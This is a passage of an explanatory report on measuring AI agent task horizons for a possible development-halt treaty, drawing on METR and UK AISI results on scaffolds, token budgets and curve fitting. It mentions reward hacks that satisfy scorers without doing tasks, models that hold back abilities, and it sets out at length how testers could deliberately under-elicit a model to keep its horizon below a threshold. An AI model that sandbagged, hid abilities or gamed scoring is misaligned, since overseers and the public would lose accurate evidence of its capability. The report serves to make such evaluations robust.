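# Elicitation standards for measuring AI agent task horizons under a halt treaty

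## Task horizons and the test set-up that produces them

A task horizon expresses what an AI agent can do as a length of human working time. An agent with a 50% task horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 under the name "time horizon" and has since published figures for more than thirty models.

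Most AI benchmarks report a percentage score on a fixed set of questions. These scores stop being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly, and scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Measuring tasks by how many hours they take people puts GPT-2, from 2019, and today's models on a single scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits METR's chart of horizons over time with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development.

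A task horizon is a number of hours, so it could serve as a legal trigger. States could agree to stop specified kinds of AI development once any agent's horizon passed a set length, the halt threshold. The testing method would then matter a great deal, because a horizon describes a model together with its test set-up: the software, tools, limits, number of attempts and scoring rules.

### Timing people and fitting the curve

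Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, an average that limits the effect of one very slow person. METR had no usable human times for 21 tasks, so researchers estimated their length.

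Then AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and calls it repeatedly until the task is finished or time runs out. A run is one attempt at one task, from start to submission or cut-off. A program scores each run as a pass or a failure. A model's output varies from run to run, so testers repeat every task several times and use the share of passes as the success rate.

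Success rates fall as tasks get longer for people. METR summarises that fall by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve, to success against the logarithm of human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success on tasks of that length. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope b sets how sharply the chance of success drops as tasks lengthen. The fitting procedure picks the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

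Solving the formula for task length gives the horizon at any other success rate p, which is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b). The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/b).

Suppose a hypothetical agent has h = 8 hours and b = 1. Its 50% horizon is eight hours, and its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or two hours. The curve predicts that it will succeed on 89% of runs at one-hour tasks and 17% at forty-hour tasks. A second agent with the same h but a flatter slope, b = 0.8, has an 80% horizon of only 85 minutes. Among the real models that Kwa and colleagues measured, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If a treaty set a threshold in hours without specifying the success rate, the permitted horizon could therefore differ by about that factor depending on whether the 50% or 80% rate was used.

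The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish far faster. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, so the agent's chance on any one task may be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Equal multiples of the horizon also need not reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours,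 though both are tenfold increases.

### METR's procedure and the tester's choices

The choice of tasks affects an agent's measured horizon. When METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mainly because the tasks had changed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

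Horizons also depend on which people are timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues in METR's code. Because METR's tasks assume someone new to the work, its horizons are longer than they would be if they were based on insiders' times. METR's averages also leave out failed human attempts. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for these in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, every horizon rose, by 28% to 47%.

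The steps that follow come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page on which it posts its measurements.

The tester first sets up access to the model. If anyone can download the model's weights, this includes finding a company that runs it correctly. If the model is unreleased, the developer has to give the tester access. In both cases, someone chooses which version to test.

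The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. METR does this on a small development set, separate from the tasks used for the final measurement, so that the tester can adjust the set-up without tuning it to those tasks. The tester chooses a scaffold, which may be general-purpose, such as ReAct or Triframe, or a developer's own coding product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The tester also makes small changes to deal with what METR calls "spurious failures", where the agent fails because of something in the set-up that has little to do with its ability. The tester has to use judgment in deciding how many scaffolds to try, which failures to treat as spurious and when to stop improving the set-up.

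After settling the set-up, METR runs the agent six times on each task in the larger test set (the 2025 paper used eight runs), for about a thousand runs in all. The tester decides how many runs to make and how to combine the results. METR averages them, so an agent that solves a task in one run out of six gets a sixth of the credit. The tester also sets a time limit and a token budget, which caps how many tokens (the word fragments that language models take in and produce) an agent may use in one run before the software stops it.

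After the runs, METR checks for reward hacks, in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without properly doing the task. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to rescore them. Unnoticed reward hacks make the measured horizon too long. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens, because running out makes the horizon too short. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

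Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve and tasks. METR (2026) tried several reasonable alternatives to its standard curve, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR also reran the analysis without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. The 50% horizon barely changed for most models, but for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks at which that model was unusually good. If a treaty had set its threshold at eight hours, the decision whether to count those tasks, which could be defended either way, would have determined whether development stopped.

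This statistical uncertainty is large (the confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction), but a treaty could deal with much of it by fixing the tasks and the analysis in advance. The set-up around the model is harder to fix in advance, because what counts as a good scaffold or an adequate budget changes with each new model.

### The figures of November 2026

By the spring of 2026 the suite of 228 tasks could no longer reliably measure the best models. In May METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. METR published an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

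The leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the frontier task horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to The Information's coverage as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). This is faster than METR's earlier estimates of about seven months per doubling for 2019 to 2025 and, in the January 2026 revision, a little over four months for models released since 2023.

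Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The models did much worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The week-long horizon therefore describes work whose success a program can check, and an agreement that relied on it would regulate that kind of ability.

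### Why a halt agreement reverses the incentive

When a company launches a product, it wants its model to score well. It will supply a good scaffold, pay for plenty of tokens and complain if an outside tester's set-up makes the model look worse than it is. Testers can therefore rely on the developer to tell them if they have missed something that would raise the score.

A halt agreement removes that help. The developer must stop work if the horizon is above the threshold and can continue if it is below, so it has a reason to prefer a low number. A government that sees its national companies as a strategic asset has the same reason. Neither would need to falsify anything. The tester could use an ordinary scaffold, set a small budget, run each task once and report every result truthfully, and the measured horizon would still be short.

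Under-elicitation is testing that yields a lower result than the model could reach with reasonable further effort, whether by accident or by design. It is hard to prove because, although an honest pass shows that the agent can do the task, a failed run shows only that this model did not do it in this set-up on this occasion, and either the model or the set-up may be at fault. Kwa and colleagues read through 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and attributed half of them to the agent giving up too early. The model may have been unable to go further, or a scaffold that sent it back to check its work might have rescued some of those runs, and it would take another test to find out.

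Even researchers with no stake in a low score have trouble telling whether a failure comes from the model or from the test set-up. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents had six days to carry out a research project using OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that had reliability problems at the time. Two-thirds of the study's respondents said that the scaffold's limits might explain a failed run. The study argues that more time would not have changed its main results, which is plausible but rests on judgment. It also notes that Anthropic had deliberately limited the abilities of one of its models, Fable 5, in frontier AI research. A horizon measured on a restricted version like this could be shorter than what the developer's staff can get from the same underlying model.

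A small drop in success rate causes a large drop in measured horizon. The formula above sets the odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) equal to (h/t)^b. Suppose a poor set-up halves those odds at every task length, so that the invented agent with b = 1 passes a third of its runs at eight-hour tasks instead of half. Its measured horizon drops from eight hours to four. With a flatter slope of b = 0.8, it drops to about 3.4 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer whose agent is measured at half its proper horizon gains close to four months before the threshold applies, and one whose agent is measured at a quarter gains more than seven.

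Six levers can produce such a reading:

- A basic scaffold with few tools can leave a capable model unable to keep track of a long task or to act on what it knows.
- A small token budget stops the agent while it is still working, and the scorer records a failure.
- A single attempt hides what the agent could do if it had several and could keep the best.
- Scoring rules determine what happens to disputed runs, and a tester who counts every run with a forbidden shortcut as a failure gets a shorter horizon.
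- Without training access, meaning permission to train the model further as part of the test, a tester may miss abilities that the model has learned to hold back.
- Later improvements in scaffolds and training can raise what the same model achieves after the official result is on file.

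## Agent software and tools: METR's comparison of four scaffolds

METR measures most horizons with two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and some readers suspected that METR's plainer scaffolds understated the models' abilities. In February 2026, METR tested this by running one model from each company in both kinds of scaffold.

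### How the four scaffolds work

ReAct is a simple loop in which the model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. An agent repairing a program, for example, might run it, read the error message, change a line and run it again.

Triframe uses more computation for each step. Before every action, an adviser subagent (a separate call to the model with its own instructions) works out a strategy. Several actor subagents then propose next actions in parallel, and several rater subagents compare the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated action. METR first wrote Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, and thinks it suits reasoning models in general.

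Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents at any point to search a large codebase or plan its next steps. Both products give the model much more elaborate instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including to keep a to-do list on long tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tuned these products to their own models, whereas METR has not tuned ReAct or Triframe to any company's models.

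### The February 2026 comparison

METR had already measured horizons for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, using its new task suite. Each model had the same token budget in both scaffolds, 8 million tokens per run for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Quadrupling the budget for Claude Code barely changed its horizon. METR connected the two products to its test infrastructure with existing adapters and made two small changes so that the software showed the agent how many tokens it had left and resent model requests that timed out.

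METR then looked for technical faults by reading the records of runs on tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own scaffold. In some runs, the scoring program had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. This search favoured Claude Code and Codex, because METR looked for faults that had lowered their scores but not for faults that had lowered those of ReAct or Triframe.

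Even after these repairs, neither product was clearly better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks and runs used. METR says that for its horizon estimates, it redraws task families, tasks and runs at random from the original data. It draws with replacement, so a task may appear several times in one sample and not at all in another. Fitting the success curve to each sample gives a slightly different horizon for each scaffold. The share is the percentage of samples in which one scaffold's horizon is longer than the other's.

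A share close to 0% or 100% would mean that one scaffold came out ahead in almost every sample. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant when the share is below 2.5% or above 97.5%, and neither of METR's results is close to those limits. The 14.5% result somewhat favors Triframe, which was ahead in the other 85.5% of samples.

The shares do not measure the size of the difference, and a result this uncertain does not prove that the scaffolds are equally good. If the bootstrap results roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a share of 14.5% puts Triframe about 1.06 standard errors ahead of Codex. If one standard error were a factor of 1.4, for example, Triframe's horizon would be about 43% longer than Codex's, and the near-tie for Opus 4.5 would be compatible with either scaffold's true horizon being almost double the other's. If it were a factor of 1.1,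 Triframe's horizon would be 11% longer, and either scaffold could still have a true advantage of about 21% with Opus 4.5. The true standard error is probably smaller than the wide confidence intervals around each horizon suggest, because both scaffolds face the same tasks and a sample with many hard tasks shortens both horizons.

The failed runs suggest why commercial coding agents have no large advantage here. People mostly use these agents interactively, reading the output and correcting the agent as it works, but METR's tests run without a user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by writing a short report to a user and offering to do more work, though no one was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, noticed only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Another task allowed a limited number of queries to a function, and in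 several runs the same agent used up most of them with an automated script that never printed the answers.

METR thought both products might do moderately better with small changes, such as instructions not to give up early. It also acknowledged that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might use that scaffold much better, though probably not by enough to more than double the horizon.

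METR also had preliminary measurements of each model in the other general-purpose scaffold. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe. If this holds up, tests under a treaty that permitted only one of these scaffolds would understate the time horizon of the model that does better in the other.

### A larger gap, with OpenAI's own product

METR had found a much bigger difference three months earlier. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about two hours and 42 minutes with its own scaffold and under an hour with the Codex scaffold. METR could not run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks and called the finding preliminary, but it thought the task sets were reasonably comparable.

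At face value, the choice of scaffold changed the horizon by a factor of at least 2.7. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that is more than five months of progress. The lower figure came from OpenAI's own software, Codex, which a treaty inspector might well have accepted as the fairest choice. METR suspected that Codex was built for a different way of working from the one METR's tasks need.

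METR also tried a simple scaffold with autocompaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long run so that the model can keep working when its context (the text it can take in at once) fills up. This scaffold too seemed to do worse than METR's main one, which METR had worked on far more. Requiring a feature such as context management would therefore not guarantee a good test, because the quality of the rest of the scaffold also matters.

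The gap for GPT-5 in February was much less clear. By then METR was testing a different model with a newer version of Codex, and it had fixed scoring faults. The two tests cannot show which of these changes explain the difference, but they show that a result for one model and scaffold version may not carry over to the next.

### What changed when METR moved to Inspect

METR's January 2026 revision provides another measurement of how much the software around a model matters. METR enlarged the task suite and moved its tests from Vivaria, a system it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The scaffolds also changed somewhat. On Vivaria, METR had mainly used Triframe and Modular, which is closely related to ReAct.

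METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. Some of the others were no longer available, and models as old as GPT-3 would have needed large changes to the software that lets them use tools. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. For example, the estimate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 94 minutes to 121, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 rose from 86 to 101.

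To separate the effect of the infrastructure from that of the new tasks, METR compared five models in both systems on the old tasks:

| Model | 50% horizon on Vivaria | 50% horizon on Inspect | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
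| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

Much of this variation is noise. When METR compared scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. METR took this as reasonable evidence that those two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. The 34% rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not significant in the same comparison.

The gap in o3's results nearly disappeared on the enlarged suite, where its horizon was 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect. The horizons of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also differed by only about a minute between the two systems. Moving carefully from one competent system to another thus had a small average effect, but it could still shift a single model's measured horizon by a third, which would matter to a developer whose model was close to the halt threshold.

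### Missing tools and deliberately poor scaffolds

All four scaffolds in the February comparison let the model act, see what happened and correct its mistakes over many steps. METR wanted them to work and repaired the faults it found. The similar results therefore come from a narrow range of good set-ups and are weak evidence of what would happen if a tester removed something all four provide.

A tester who wanted a low time-horizon estimate could give the agent no command line, so that it could write programs but not run them. The tester could also set the scaffold to cut off long error messages or to end a run whenever a request timed out. Accidental faults could be left unfixed too, such as a scoring program that rejects correct answers because of stray spaces.

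Missing tools measurably affect a model's time horizon. While checking failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found problems with seven of the 170 tasks. Some assumed tools or access that the agent lacked, and others had ambiguous instructions. Excluding all seven raised the model's horizon by 28%, from two hours and 42 minutes to three hours and 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by about the same proportion.

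This probably overstates the effect, because METR looked for faulty tasks only among the failures and would have missed any that wrongly passed an agent. Still, about 4% of the tasks were enough to change the result by more than a quarter.

The curve from the previous section shows how a missing tool does this. Suppose that a fraction q of tasks, at every length, cannot be done without a tool that the agent lacks. Its success rate becomes

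p(t) = (1 − q) / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Setting this equal to one half gives a task length of h × (1 − 2q)^(1/b). For the hypothetical agent with a horizon of eight hours and b = 1, the length at which it passes half its runs drops to 6.4 hours if a tenth of tasks need the missing tool, and to 4.8 hours if a fifth do.

The effect at 80% success is far greater. When a tenth of tasks are impossible, the length at which this agent passes 80% of its runs halves from two hours to one. When a fifth are impossible, the agent stays below 80% at every task length, because it fails all of the impossible tasks and some of the others. (METR's standard curve assumes that success approaches 100% on very short tasks, so fitting it to these results would give somewhat different numbers.) A treaty that used the 80% horizon would therefore need an especially strict rule on tools.

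### What a scaffold rule could require

The simplest rule would name a reference scaffold and require every party to use it. Inspectors could read its code, check that its tools worked and compare results between countries. But a single scaffold would suit some models better than others, and someone would have to update it as models changed. A party that benefited from low readings would have a reason to delay the update.

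A developer's interface can also make a reference scaffold less effective. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the interface OpenAI provided had no setting for requesting several replies at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens per action. METR raised the budget to compensate. A rule that specified the scaffold would also need to specify these access conditions.

Another option is to require the developer's own best scaffold. The developer knows its model well and may have internal tools that nobody else has seen, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it has handed over its best scaffold. For the same test, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR relied on that statement without verifying it. Under a halt agreement, such a statement would deserve less trust, and the word "drastically" would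 let a developer withhold a tool that raised the horizon by half. The Codex result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that even a developer's flagship product can give a lower reading than another scaffold.

The most robust of these rules would require both tests and count the higher result. A developer could then gain nothing by submitting a weak scaffold, because the reference result would still count. A better scaffold would raise the result only if the developer disclosed it, so the rule would still need to require developers to disclose their internal tools and include a way to check compliance.

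Running both tests would roughly double the work, adding about a thousand runs at METR's current scale. It would also push results up slightly, because the higher of two noisy measurements tends to be too high. If two scaffolds were equally good and the standard error of the difference between them was a factor of 1.4, the higher result would overstate the horizon by about 14% on average, compared with 4% if the standard error was a factor of 1.1. More runs would reduce the part of this error that comes from chance in the agent's attempts.

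The rule should compare the two horizons for the whole test suite. Picking the better scaffold separately for each task would reward lucky runs. METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best result of any tested agent on every task, and got about ten hours, compared with two hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR did not think anyone could build an agent that would come close to that horizon with only one attempt per task.

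Comparing scaffolds task by task is more useful for finding faults. METR found its problem with spaces and line breaks by reading runs on tasks where one scaffold did far worse than another. A treaty could require testers to examine all such tasks, whichever scaffold did worse, then fix any faults and rerun the tasks before reporting a horizon.

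## Token budgets: the UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured horizons on cybersecurity tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per run, far less than METR allowed in its comparison of scaffolds. In 2026 AISI compared this budget with one of 50 million tokens, and the leading 80% horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14 with the larger budget.

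AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends that testers publish a capability curve instead of a single score. The curve plots performance against the compute available to the agent, measured here in tokens. If the curve is still rising where the test ends, the score at that point is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

These budgets allow less work than they appear to, because testers often count the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and the model rereads its whole context at every step. An agent with 100,000 tokens of notes and tool output in its context uses 10 million tokens in 100 steps, though it writes only a small part of them. A treaty that set a budget would have to specify which tokens count, because 10 million output tokens allow far more work than 10 million tokens in total.

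### AISI's cyber horizons at two budgets

AISI used its suite of capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that experts were timed on more than a third of the tasks, and that AISI relied on experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours.

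AISI chose the limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, and it acknowledged that the limit understated what the best models could do. It also set the limit because, without one, models passed so many tasks that AISI could not calculate a horizon. A developer that wanted a low horizon estimate could give the same reasons for a small budget.

For the later comparison, AISI ran agents with large token budgets and used those runs to calculate results for smaller budgets. If an agent captured the flag after 6 million tokens, the run counts as a success at 50 million and a failure at 2.5 million. AISI then fitted a logistic curve, much as METR does. The fit included a penalty on extreme values, which can otherwise arise when a model passes almost every task.

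With a larger token budget, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours, a factor of six. The leading horizon rose by a factor of seven, which equals about ten months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. The largest difference METR found when comparing scaffolds was much smaller, a factor of 2.7. If a treaty had set its threshold at an 80% horizon of eight hours, the leading models would have been well below it on the smaller budget and well above it on the larger one. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget passed 10 million tokens.

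The direction of this effect is clearer than its size. The 14-hour figure is longer than any task in the suite, so it depends on extending the curve beyond the data, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The two-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with results for the best models. AISI reported that, with 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The two-hour figure probably comes from the trend line AISI fitted through successive leading models, and these two models performed above that line.

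AISI's way of simulating a small budget may also exaggerate the gap. An agent that knows it has only 2.5 million tokens may skip some checks and submit sooner, and so succeed within the limit on some tasks it would otherwise have finished later. But a tester who wanted a low reading would not have to tell the agent about the limit.

Token budgets also affect how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If the 60% difference also held over the longer period which that estimate covers, the doubling time at the larger budget would be about 2.9 months, and the ratio between the horizons measured at the two budgets would double roughly every eight months. A treaty could therefore not correct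 low-budget results by multiplying them by a fixed factor.

The gap widens because newer models make better use of long runs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with the security company Irregular, explains that older models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so a larger token budget mostly led to more failure. Models released from November 2025 onward could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

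### Why a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks

Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI plotted the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve a task against human completion time, for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The relationship is a power law:

N = c × t^a

Here N is the number of tokens, t is the human time in hours, and c is the number of tokens that a one-hour task needs. AISI's fitted exponent a is roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that is ten times as long needs about five times as many tokens at the low end of that range and ten times as many at the high end. A budget of B tokens therefore cuts off tasks longer than (B/c)^(1/a) hours.

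Suppose a one-hour task needs a million tokens and the exponent is 1. A budget of 2.5 million tokens is then enough for tasks of up to 2.5 hours, and a budget of 50 million is enough for tasks of up to 50 hours. These invented numbers are close to one real case. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

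With the smaller budget, the hypothetical agent from the earlier sections, which has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of b = 1, would still pass 76% of runs on tasks of two and a half hours but none on longer tasks. The longest tasks on which it passes at least half its runs would therefore shrink from eight hours to two and a half. The limit for passing 80% would stay at two hours, because tasks that short fit within the budget. A token cap thus shortens the 50% horizon first, whereas a missing tool reduces the 80% horizon most. In practice, tasks of the same length need different numbers of tokens, so the cut-off is gradual and a curve fitted to the results would shift at both success rates.

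AISI also gives rounded examples, in which an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. Taken literally, these numbers rise much faster than the fitted exponent implies. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies human time by 60, which should multiply tokens by 18 to 60, but in the examples tokens grow by a factor of a thousand. The exponent is the better guide because it comes from the data. If an hour-long task needs 5 million tokens, the exponent implies that a 40-hour task needs 66 to 200 million.

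Even so, a budget based on this formula would be a minimum. For each task, AISI used the successful run that used the fewest tokens, and a fair test has to allow enough tokens for ordinary runs. The data also omit tasks that needed more tokens than the tester allowed, which probably makes the exponent too low.

The power law may shift as models improve. Mythos Preview solved tasks of eight hours or more with under 2.5 million tokens each, well below the rate in the example above. AISI has tested the power law only on software and cyber tasks, and the scatter around it is wide. Evaluators under a treaty could use it to choose a starting budget, but would need to refit it for each generation of models.

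### Where extra tokens help and where they do not

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger budgets matter outside cybersecurity. The team, mostly from AISI, ran six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks using a single ReAct-style scaffold. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without.

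The budgets went up to 30 million tokens, but some of the models could take in only 200,000 at once. The scaffold therefore used compaction, replacing the earlier steps with a summary written by the model whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. Without compaction or something like it, long runs would end when the context filled up, however large the budget.

The scaffold also let agents submit more than once, which by itself raised scores. The table shows how much performance improved between the top of each benchmark's usual budget range and the study's limit. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, gives each gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

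| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
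| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Much of the contrast comes from the different starting budgets. TerminalBench's budget grew by only 37%, which helps explain its small gain, and its rate of improvement was close to FrontierMath's. SWE-Bench Pro started with an already generous budget, so its 0.3-point change is compatible with another AISI finding, that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath result is less reliable than it looks, since the study used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models.

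The power law may also explain why raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million made so little difference in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). In METR's other measurements, this model's 50% horizon was between four and a half and five hours. At a million tokens per hour of human work, tasks of that length fit within 8 million tokens, so the smaller budget may already have been large enough. The check covered one model in one scaffold and is weak evidence about models that can do a week's work.

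McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps when an agent can use it to search, revise and check its work. In a capture-the-flag task, an agent can test an attack, see it fail and try another, but on HealthBench it has nothing to test its medical advice against, and all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

SWE-Bench Pro fits this explanation less well, because agents can run code there too. But the tests that decide the score run only after the agent submits, so an agent can settle on a wrong answer. In the runs without feedback, 92% ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer and 8% because it ran out of tokens, compared with about a third on TerminalBench. Counting the runs that end at the cap is an easy way to check whether a budget is too tight, though an agent may also use up its tokens on an approach that would never have worked.

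Limits on time can have the same effect as limits on tokens. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of how well models break ciphers, gave agents two hours per task. When it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 sixteen hours, the model's wins in the first tier rose from 42 to 47 out of 49. The paper concluded that the extra time let the model build and run attacks, and did not reveal new skill at finding them. That distinction hardly matters for a task horizon, because an agent gets credit for an attack only if it finishes. A rule on tokens would therefore also need a rule on time, because a tester could otherwise grant a huge token budget and stop the run early.

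### Checking whether the curve has levelled off

McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast performance is still rising at the end of a test with this formula:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

Here y(cap) is the success rate at the full budget, and y(cap/2) is the success rate at half that budget. Dividing by log10(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from the last doubling into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. The study counts anything below 1 percentage point as weak remaining growth.

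Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of runs by 25 million tokens and on 43% by 50 million. Doubling the tokens adds 3 points, which is about 10 points per tenfold increase (3 divided by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2). The curve is still rising at ten times the study's mark, so the tester should not treat 43% as the agent's limit.

By this measure, all ten models tested on AISI's cyber suite were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving.

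The check takes little extra work because it uses runs the tester already has. It is also strict, since a test of 1,000 runs falls below the 1-point mark only if no more than three runs first succeed in the second half of the budget.

A treaty would need to apply the check to long tasks separately, because a suite with many short tasks can produce a flat curve while agents are still running out of tokens on the tasks nearest the threshold. METR's January 2026 suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which gives 186 runs at six per task. A single late success among those runs would give a rate of 1.8 points, which is over the mark. Testers would need many more long tasks or a looser mark for this group.

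A flat curve can also come from a poor set-up. Timeouts, step limits and poor context handling can all stop an agent from using its tokens well. A developer could choose a scaffold that makes the agent lose track of its task after 5 million tokens, run it to 50 million and present a flat curve. The check would show that the budget was large enough for that scaffold, but an agent with a better scaffold might have kept improving.

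A curve can also appear to be still rising when it has levelled off. METR gave Opus 4.5 the larger budget because its curve in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, but this turned out to be a false alarm. METR had pointed out that agents with too few tokens may rush to submit many answers just before the limit, which would produce a sudden rise at the end of a curve. Under a halt agreement, the rule should tolerate some false alarms, because a false alarm requires another round of testing by the developer, while a false plateau could let development continue past the threshold.

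All of this requires testers to record how many tokens each agent had used when it succeeded, but many do not publish even the token limit. Of 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues checked for the benchmarks in their study, 42 gave no token budget and 47 gave no time limit.

### What an adequate budget costs

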